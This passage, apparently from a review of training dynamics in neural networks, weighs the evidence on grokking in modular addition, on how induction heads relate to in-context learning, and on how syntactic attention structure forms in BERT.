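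This success supports an account of how neurons come to have their frequencies, but it provides little evidence about whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. These networks add the inputs for *a* and *b* before the neurons apply their nonlinearity, and with squaring neurons their logits contain the factor cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), much like the Pizza's. This factor follows from the network's design, whichever frequencies win.

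### Deriving the waves from the training data

He and colleagues write the weights as waves from the start, which assumes that waves are the right units. Wang and colleagues begin with the training data instead. Their probability signatures are conditional frequencies in the data, such as how often each pair of second number and answer occurs when the first number is *x*. When the weights are small, these frequencies determine the main part of each training step.

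In modular addition, the answer is the second number shifted by *x* places, so the signature for each *x* acts as a shift. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Waves are the patterns that all the shifts preserve in this way, so the training equations, written in terms of waves, separate into one set per frequency. The competition between frequencies can therefore be derived without looking inside a trained network.

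The waves were already well known, so deriving them again is a weak test. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. For this task, the signatures preserve the Hadamard basis, a set of 64 patterns of +1s and −1s. Each pattern records whether a particular subset of the six binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on this task, the neurons that grew were increasingly dominated by single patterns, as the method predicted.

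The XOR result supports the claim that the structure of the task determines the units of learning. However, Chughtai and colleagues' account leads to the same patterns, because XOR is a group operation and these patterns are its irreducible representations. The result therefore doesn't favour probability signatures over a group-based explanation.

The derivation also implies that learning depends on how a neuron's response curves near zero. In line with this, networks with squaring neurons generalized well, while networks with tanh neurons, whose response has no curvature at zero, generalized poorly. He and colleagues ran a related test on a finished network. Replacing its ReLUs with absolute values or squares left accuracy at 100%, but replacing them with *x* or *x*³ reduced it to about 4%, the level of guessing. Unlike the forecasts of winning frequencies, this test is evidence about the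 finished algorithm, because it shows that the network's accuracy depends on the part of the neuron's response that is the same for *x* and −*x*.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that weight decay favours the circuit with smaller weights, an idea Nanda and colleagues had also proposed. They develop it into a theory with new predictions. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm, and they argue that the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

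This explains the eventual switch, and also the delay if the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, one that generalized and one that didn't. The simulation grokked when the generalizing table was more efficient and slower to learn. When the generalizing table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally quickly, there was no delay.

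The theory's new predictions come from asking how efficiency depends on the number of training examples, *D*. Let *N*_gen be the norm that the generalizing circuit needs to produce logits of a certain size, and *N*_mem(*D*) the norm that the memorizing circuit needs. The generalizing circuit already answers any new example correctly, so *N*_gen should not depend on *D*. The memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so *N*_mem(*D*) should rise. A handful of examples is presumably cheaper to memorize than to generalize from. The two norms should then be equal at some critical size:

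*N*_mem(*D*_crit) = *N*_gen

Weight decay favours generalization above this size and memorization below it. The theory doesn't give a value for *D*_crit, but it implies that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect it, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

Varma and colleagues first tested the assumptions about efficiency, using the same transformer design and modulus as Nanda and colleagues. They trained networks on questions with random answers to isolate memorization. For generalization, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which waves in *a* + *b* accounted for more than 95% of the logits' size. As expected, the norm needed for a given logit rose with *D* in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks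 were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

They also followed both circuits through one training run. Their progress measure for the generalizing circuit was the part of the correct logit made up of waves in *a* + *b* at all 56 frequencies, so they did not have to select key frequencies afterwards. They attributed the rest of the logit to memorization. The network answered every training question correctly by step 200, the generalizing part overtook the memorizing part by about step 1,500, and test loss began to fall at step 3,500. Varma and colleagues warn that the measure tends to overstate the generalizing circuit's contribution, because memorized answers also contribute to these waves.

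### Making a network lose generalization

If the balance between the circuits depends on the amount of data, training a network that has already grokked on less data should reverse the change. Varma and colleagues call this reversal ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 questions, with ten runs at each of seven subset sizes.

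The networks kept answering the remaining training questions perfectly. Their accuracy on the other questions, which they had also trained on earlier, collapsed with the smallest subsets but not with larger ones. The transition was sharp and occurred at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Nine other tasks also showed ungrokking, and on most of them the transition again didn't depend on weight decay.

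Varma and colleagues derived this prediction before they or, as far as they knew, anyone else had seen the effect. The prediction is also surprising. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but here the training added nothing new.

The loss of accuracy alone would not be strong evidence for the theory, because a network drifting at random among solutions that fit its training data would also tend to lose accuracy on questions that no longer constrained it. Random drift gives no reason to expect the threshold to be sharp or to stay in place when weight decay changes, so those two findings are stronger evidence.

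These predictions support the claim that a generalizing and a memorizing solution compete and that the amount of data determines which one wins. They don't identify the generalizing solution, because the derivation assumes only a circuit whose norm doesn't grow with the dataset. That circuit could be a Clock, a Pizza or something nobody has described.

### Partial generalization near the critical size

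Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Training might then settle on one of them, or on a mixture with middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues say their theory doesn't determine which will happen, so this is a weaker test than ungrokking.

Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clear partial generalization, which they call semi-grokking, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 questions, accuracy hovered around 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. They suspect that many of the six would also have generalized fully with more training.

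Together, the two experiments pose a problem for the theory. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 training questions, while networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point shouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

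*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) later reported similar thresholds for small transformers on modular addition and on two collections of online reviews. In one series, networks took about 3,500 steps to generalize at the critical data size and about 500 with plentiful data, and below the critical size they only memorized. This extends the range of the phenomenon, but most explanations of grokking would predict that too little data prevents generalization.

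The most serious objection to the theory is that it depends on weight decay, yet grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete for this reason, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar, weaker preference for efficient circuits. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes networks that also lost generalization without weight decay, after about ten million steps on their original dataset. The amount of data never changed, so crossing the critical dataset size can't explain the loss, and a loss of generalization is not by itself evidence that circuit efficiency is the cause.

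### Accounts of the delay that name no algorithm

In the *Omnigrok* account, a network generalizes when weight decay has brought its norm close to a suitable value. Several experiments fit this account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs that had a delay between the two. How fast the norm fell predicted when a network would grok, but the norm at memorization did not.

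*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests whether the inverse relation between delay and weight decay that Liu and colleagues found in a toy network also holds for modular addition. With a modulus of 97, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 reduced the average time to generalize from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six instead of the predicted ten. A version of the delay that corrects for how far the norm fell should have been constant, but it dropped from 625 to 434. The law is a fair approximation within this range but fails outside it, where no network grokked at a weight decay of 0.01 and only three of ten did at 2.

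However, the networks of Truong and colleagues grokked at a constant norm. In a grokking run by He and colleagues, trained on 75% of the questions, the norm was still rising when test loss dropped sharply, and it fell only during the slow final approach to perfect accuracy. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its norm increased. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the size of each training step relative to the weights matters more than the norm. Networks whose weights were repeatedly rescaled to their original norm generalized quickly and consistently, as this argument predicts.

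A different account attributes the delay to a shift from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In the lazy stage, the weights move so little that the network effectively answers new questions by comparing them with training questions, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. In the rich stage, the network's internal features change, which changes the measure of similarity.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a lazy network, which behaves like a fixed kernel, can't generalize on modular addition unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus. Training treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols, so the kernel would have to work equally well for every relabelling of the addition table, and no kernel can do this with little data. They also proved that networks that fit the training data with suitably small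 weights can generalize from a much smaller fraction.

In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then it changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights could remove the delay in generalization. They thus explain why memorization comes first, whereas the circuit efficiency explanation relies on the assumption that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

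| Result | Circuit efficiency | Weight norm | Lazy to rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization arrives late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger weight decay shortens the delay | Yes | Yes | Only if weight decay drives the shift |
| Smaller starting weights can remove the delay | Compatible | Yes | Yes |
| A grokked network loses generalization on less data | Yes | Not from the norm alone | Not from the shift alone |
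| Weight decay does not move that threshold | Yes | No prediction | No prediction |
| Which frequencies win | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

Ungrokking favours circuit efficiency over the other two accounts as they stand, but a norm-based account could make the same prediction, without referring to circuits, if one assumption were added. The assumption is that weight decay eventually leads to the network with the smallest norm that fits the training data. If a small dataset can be memorized with a small norm, that network will be a memorizing one, and a grokked network should drift towards it.

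Efficiency could still become evidence about algorithms, because researchers can measure it. If Clock and Pizza networks need different norms to produce the same logits, they should lose generalization at different dataset sizes. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency varies with a network's key frequencies. A researcher could measure the norms for both algorithms, predict which networks will ungrok first, and then remove some of the training data. The researcher would also need to measure how efficiently each type of network memorizes, since the change in attention that produces Pizza networks may affect memorization too.

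## Induction heads: a mechanism score and the onset of in-context learning

All the tasks so far have exact answers, which let researchers write down formulas for a network's logits. Ordinary text has no such formula, so nobody can derive a restricted loss for a whole language model in the same way. Researchers can still hypothesize what one kind of component does, score every component on that behavior, and track the scores through training.

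Induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights.

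### How an induction head works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. Suppose the text so far is "blue pen red cup blue". An induction head makes "pen" a more likely continuation, because "pen" followed "blue" the last time. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, known as a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "pen" now also holds the information that "blue" came before.
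2. At the final "blue", the induction head looks for positions where the preceding token was "blue". It finds "pen".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "pen".

Olsson and colleagues call the second step prefix matching and the third copying. The procedure works for any tokens, so they tested for it by giving the model a random sequence followed by the same sequence again, where knowledge of language doesn't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should find.

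Unlike the key frequencies in modular addition, this score does not depend on the finished network, so it avoids one source of hindsight. But it measures only the second step. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

### Two changes in the same window

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4. (Their formal definition subtracts in the other order, which only reverses the sign.)

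"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers during training, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For large models, this window is 1% to 2% of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-layer circuit, showed none of these changes.

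The models' new mistakes are also informative. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the window on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. This mistake follows from an induction head but not from a general improvement in using context, though the example is only a single paragraph.

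The coincidence in time is weaker evidence in the large models than in the small ones. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. The window covers a single doubling, so only about one checkpoint fell inside it. They also suggest a possible common cause, that models may first learn to combine heads from different layers during this window, which would allow induction heads to form along with other useful circuits.

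### Changing the architecture to move the onset

To get evidence beyond a coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares a query, which is a vector computed from the current token, with a key, which is a vector computed at each earlier position. It takes most of its information from positions where the two match. For prefix matching, the key has to describe the token before its own position, and a previous-token head normally supplies this information.

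The modified models, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key" models, supply it directly. They replace the key at position *j* with a mixture:

σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned parameter, separate for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key comes almost entirely from the preceding token.

If induction heads cause the jump in the in-context learning score, one-layer models with smeared keys should have the jump too, and deeper models with smeared keys might have it sooner. The one-layer model did have the jump, which ordinary one-layer models lack, and the two-layer model had it earlier than its ordinary counterpart.

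This result is stronger evidence than the coincidence because both the change to the model and the predicted direction of the shift in onset came from the hypothesized mechanism. It also counts against the suggested common cause, a general ability to combine layers, because the jump occurs even in a one-layer model, which has no second layer to combine with the first. But the experiment does not show that the modified heads only copy, since any head can use information about the preceding token. Nor does it show that larger models lack additional mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning.

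They also removed heads one at a time from trained small models. In the small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. They had no such ablations for the full-scale models. Their own grading of the evidence, based on the strongest argument for each claim, reflects this gap:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with neuron layers | Large |
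|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

On its own, they rate the smeared-key experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

In large models, they also looked for induction heads that do more than copy. In their 40-layer model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped classify pairs such as "purple snake" according to labelled examples, with about 65% of its attention on examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads have a broader role, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for.

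### Which part of the circuit sets the timing

An induction circuit has several parts, and a jump in the prefix-matching score doesn't show which of them had been delaying it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated this by fixing parts of the circuit in their ideal form from the start of training, which they call clamping. The network then had to learn only the remaining parts.

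The experiments used transformers with two attention layers and a small synthetic task. Each input shows two images with random labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two, and the network has to give the matching label. The network first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

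Clamping gave these results:

| Part supplied from the start | Loss curve while the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | Abrupt drop, much as before |
| The whole first-layer step | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
| The copying step | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Everything needed for matching | Smooth decline from the start |
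| The first-layer step and copying | Nearly smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the label. Researchers had often considered copying easy and concentrated on matching. Supplying only attention to the previous token, a common progress measure for induction heads, had little effect on when in-context learning began.

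Different parts of the circuit can cause the delay. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, only matching took longer to learn. Increasing the number of labels made copying take much longer, but not matching. The full circuit formed later in both cases, so the delay alone would not have been enough to identify which part was responsible.

They illustrate the interaction with a simple model in which three vectors must jointly reproduce a target:

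L = ½ Σ (*a*ᵢ\* *b*ⱼ\* *c*ₖ\* − *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *c*ₖ)²

The starred values are the correct ones. As in the artificial parity network of Barak and colleagues, each factor changes slowly while the others are small. If *b* and *c* are correct from the start, *a* improves smoothly and the loss has no plateau.

This model also shows a weakness of progress measures. Singh and colleagues trained all three vectors normally, then substituted the correct *b* and *c* at each checkpoint and computed the loss. This progress measure for *a* still changed abruptly because *a* had interacted with a small *b* and *c* during training, not because *a* was difficult to learn. Similarly, in the transformer, progress measures correctly showed that copying was quicker to learn than the rest, but they made copying look abrupt too.

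Singh and colleagues therefore regard progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves an ablation at each checkpoint. An ablation shows what the network depends on at that checkpoint, but not whether the ablated component's development determined when the whole network improved. Clamping tests this but requires retraining, and Singh and colleagues used it only in small models on one artificial task.

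### Function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning broadly, but the term more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". It cannot get this answer by copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt.

Some evidence nevertheless seemed to connect induction heads with few-shot learning. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that in the language model OPT-66B, the heads important for few-shot learning tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than those important for tasks given without examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing heads with high prefix-matching scores impaired few-shot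 learning.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a competing explanation for in-context learning. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task, which can make a model perform the task even without useful examples. To identify them, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the average output, and measured how much the insertion helped the model give the right answer.

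The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

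This correlation can confound an ablation study, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations of each kind of head while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads affected few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

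Singh and colleagues had warned that ablations can miss components that can compensate for each other. In their network, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1% because the weaker heads made up for the loss. This is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's result, since they removed up to 20% of all heads at once, but the remaining components could still compensate.

The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two measures thus depend on different heads, and Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason their results disagree with earlier work.

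### Two explanations for one early rise

A rough calculation shows how copying alone could produce the jump Olsson and colleagues observed. Suppose 30% of the 500th tokens in a collection of texts complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text, while hardly any of the 50th tokens do. If only the predictions of these repeated tokens improve, their average loss must fall by 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83 nats, to raise the score by 0.25. This means making the right token about 2.3 times as probable, which an induction head could plausibly do for recurring names and phrases.

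The jump is therefore expected whether induction heads perform in-context learning in general or handle repetition while other heads learn tasks from examples. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1, no matter how many models show the jump.

Few-shot accuracy has a similar ambiguity. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through their published training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. The finished models depend mostly on the function-vector heads, although the onset alone would suggest that induction heads were the cause. Olsson and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, and considered their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, since mechanisms can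 change while the score stays constant.

Many individual function-vector heads also had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never observed the opposite change. They offer two conjectures:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and training replaces the simpler mechanism with the more effective one.
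- The heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied.

Both conjectures imply an early rise and a later fall in a head's induction score, so this curve doesn't favour either. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the first conjecture doesn't explain. Removing function-vector heads that lack significant induction scores does considerable damage, which is hard to reconcile with the second. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

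### Training without an incentive to copy

Within the year, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights using a method they call HAPAX, which ignores the loss on every token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens, so the model gained little from learning to copy. They trained a comparison model in the ordinary way.

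They evaluated both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. The right answer can still appear among the examples by chance, especially when a task has few possible answers, so they also ran a version of the evaluation that excluded such prompts.

| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
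| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens still reached 93.5% on random repetition, so HAPAX lost copying because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. Among the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. A high prefix-matching score therefore need not indicate a working induction head.

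The HAPAX model's loss-difference score had no abrupt jump, but its few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the ordinary model's when the examples did not include the right answer. The ordinary model's jump also disappeared when Şahin and colleagues computed the score only from tokens that copying could not predict. This supports the explanation that the jump mainly reflects repetition.

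When the right answer is absent from the examples, every answer shown there is wrong, so copying lowers accuracy and avoiding repetition raises it. The last row of the table therefore does not show that HAPAX models are better at learning tasks. The four linguistic tasks give a cleaner comparison because excluding answers made almost no difference to them. HAPAX scored about 40% on these and the ordinary model about 30%, though avoiding repetition may have helped here too. The safer conclusion is that few-shot learning survived a large reduction in copying.

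Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX, and few-shot accuracy depended on them, so they probably do not need many strong induction heads to form suddenly beforehand. A weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture remains possible, because some prefix matching survived. Şahin and colleagues suggest a reason for this. When they inserted previous-token information from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so a slight tendency towards prefix matching can exist before any training for it.

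The length of training also limits the result. The main runs ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads begin to strengthen in the Pythia models, and longer training could still show that suppressing induction heads is harmful. Each main run used one random seed, although two additional pairs of runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

### Changing the training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a result that seems to support the original hypothesis. For small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, they estimated how much each piece of training text contributed to an induction head's development. They then retrained the models, either ignoring or repeating the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the texts in the period when the heads form.

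Ignoring the influential texts delayed induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The in-context learning score changed along with the heads in both cases, which Chen and colleagues present as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning.

Their interventions are good evidence about how the heads form, but weaker evidence about what the heads do. Many of the influential texts were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Changing how much of this text a model sees could affect any mechanism that exploits repetition, not just induction heads. Random deletion controls for the amount of text but not for its repetitiveness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. They also measured in-context learning with a variant of the loss-difference score,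 so their result is compatible with the finding that few-shot learning can develop without much copying.

They also studied the formation of induction heads, and found that influential texts from earlier or later in training worked as well as those from the period of the jump. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in that period. The abrupt onset therefore doesn't require a sudden supply of special examples. This fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which steady learning of interacting parts produces an abrupt change.

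Chen and colleagues also generated artificial texts that imitated the influential patterns. Adding these texts raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in all four model sizes, even though the patterns came from the smallest model. Şahin and colleagues describe related work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by changing the weight given to individual tokens.

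### Induction heads as a success story

In *Position*, a paper on the study of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call induction heads a success story. They argue that a science of AI should be able to predict what training will produce, intervene when it goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. They acknowledge that later work has complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning, but hold that confirming such a link throughout training and across settings justifies confidence in it.

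The account of how induction heads form is better supported than their link to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues predicted the effect of a change in architecture, Singh and colleagues identified which parts delay the circuit's formation, and Chen and colleagues designed text that speeds it up. The evidence for the link to in-context learning remains strong for the loss-difference score, especially in small models, but the ablations of Yin and Steinhardt and the training experiment of Şahin and colleagues both weaken it for few-shot learning.

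Biderman and colleagues soften this conflict by describing Yin and Steinhardt's result differently from the original paper. They say that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize tasks in their weights, whereas Yin and Steinhardt report that another kind of head takes over inferring a task from examples in the prompt. Induction heads could still be the main mechanism of in-context learning if models just need in-context learning less often, as Biderman and colleagues' description suggests, but under Yin and Steinhardt's account few-shot learning has a different main mechanism.

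Studying training helped correct the original hypothesis, but mostly through interventions. Olsson and colleagues' curves looked alike across dozens of models but could not distinguish copying from few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues could distinguish them because they suppressed copying during training and measured few-shot learning with prompts that a model could not answer by copying.

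## Syntax in BERT: intervening on the measured structure during training

Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying indirectly, by ignoring the tokens that rewarded it. A more direct test is to penalize the structure that a progress measure tracks. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a masked language model. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides.

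### Reading a parse from attention

Linguists can describe a sentence by giving every word except the main one a parent, the word it depends on. In "The small bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "the" and "small" is "bird", and the parent of "ugly" is "nests". "Bird" and "nests" are the subject and object of "builds", so "builds" is the parent of both.

Earlier researchers had noticed that some of BERT's attention heads each specialize in one kind of grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. The hypothesis is that BERT relies on it to handle grammar.

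They measured the structure with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), which treats attention as a guess at the parse:

1. For each word, a head's guess at the parent is the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.
2. For each kind of relation, the measure keeps the head that guesses best.
3. The score is the share of words whose parent these chosen heads guess correctly.

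If the chosen heads find every parent in the example except that of "ugly", the score is four out of five, or 80%. Chen and colleagues computed this score on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal. The best heads can be selected separately at each checkpoint, so the score, unlike restricted loss, requires no information from the finished network.

A good score doesn't prove that a head responds to grammar. Three of the five words in the example come directly before their parent, so a head that only attends to neighbouring words could also identify many parents.

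### Structure first, then grammar

Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". Each sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities the network gives to its words when each is hidden in turn. The network is right if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

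Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random starting points and analyzed the first 300,000 steps. In all three runs, UAS jumped around step 20,000, and the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply just after UAS levelled off, while the loss was still falling. The jumps remained when they replaced the right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the amount of attention between related words.

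The hypothesis predicts this order, but a common cause could also produce it. Around this stage, BERT might learn to use nearby words better in general, which could raise UAS quickly and grammatical accuracy a little later, even if neither depended on the other.

Among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, UAS had no significant correlation with either loss or BLiMP accuracy, which also seemed to count against the hypothesis. Saphra, one of Chen's coauthors, suggests in the essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that the seeds may not vary enough in UAS to affect behaviour. Another possible explanation is that grammar requires only a certain amount of syntactic attention and all 25 models had passed that threshold, so the remaining differences had no effect.

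### Penalizing and rewarding the structure

To test whether grammatical ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on the masked tokens, and the sum runs over all parent-child pairs of words in the parse, which an automatic parser produced for the training text. For each pair, γ is the highest attention weight any head gives from one word to the other, plus the highest in the opposite direction. The added term penalizes attention between related words when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative.

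The table gives averages over three runs per setting, where a lower loss is better.

| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

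When the added term suppressed the structure throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed its usual jump. When the term promoted the structure, both rose earlier than usual. The hypothesis that a common cause produces both jumps predicts neither result, unless the added term also acts on that cause.

The effect on grammar is less certain than it appears from the averages. Each setting had only three runs, and the gap in BLiMP accuracy between ordinary and suppressed networks is slightly less than two standard errors at both checkpoints.

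In the table, grammatical accuracy follows the manipulated structure more closely than it follows overall quality as a language model. By step 300,000, the suppressed networks had reached a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary networks at step 100,000, yet their BLiMP accuracy was 62% instead of 74%. The promoted networks had the highest loss of all and still did as well as the ordinary ones on BLiMP. This is the experiment's best evidence for a specific link between the structure and grammar, because it suggests that the suppressed networks are not bad at grammar only because they are worse language models overall.

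Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. "Necessary" is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, since the suppressed networks still did better than guessing. Chen and colleagues themselves say the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

### Results that the simple hypothesis did not predict

Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training, but the promoted networks ended up much worse than ordinary ones. At step 100,000, they also averaged 0.59 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 0.74 for ordinary networks. These results suggest that the structure is not simply useful, though some of the damage may come from the reward itself, which encourages attention between related words even when that attention does not help to predict the hidden word.

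Suppression also had an unexpected benefit. At around step 6,000, the suppressed networks' loss dropped sharply, and for a while it was lower than that of both the ordinary and the promoted networks. Chen and colleagues think the suppressed networks had found an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words and less on local syntax. In support of this, the networks got better at predicting hidden words in long stretches of text before they got better in short ones, and their attention depended less on how close the other words were. On this account, the two strategies compete, and ordinary training favours the syntactic one.

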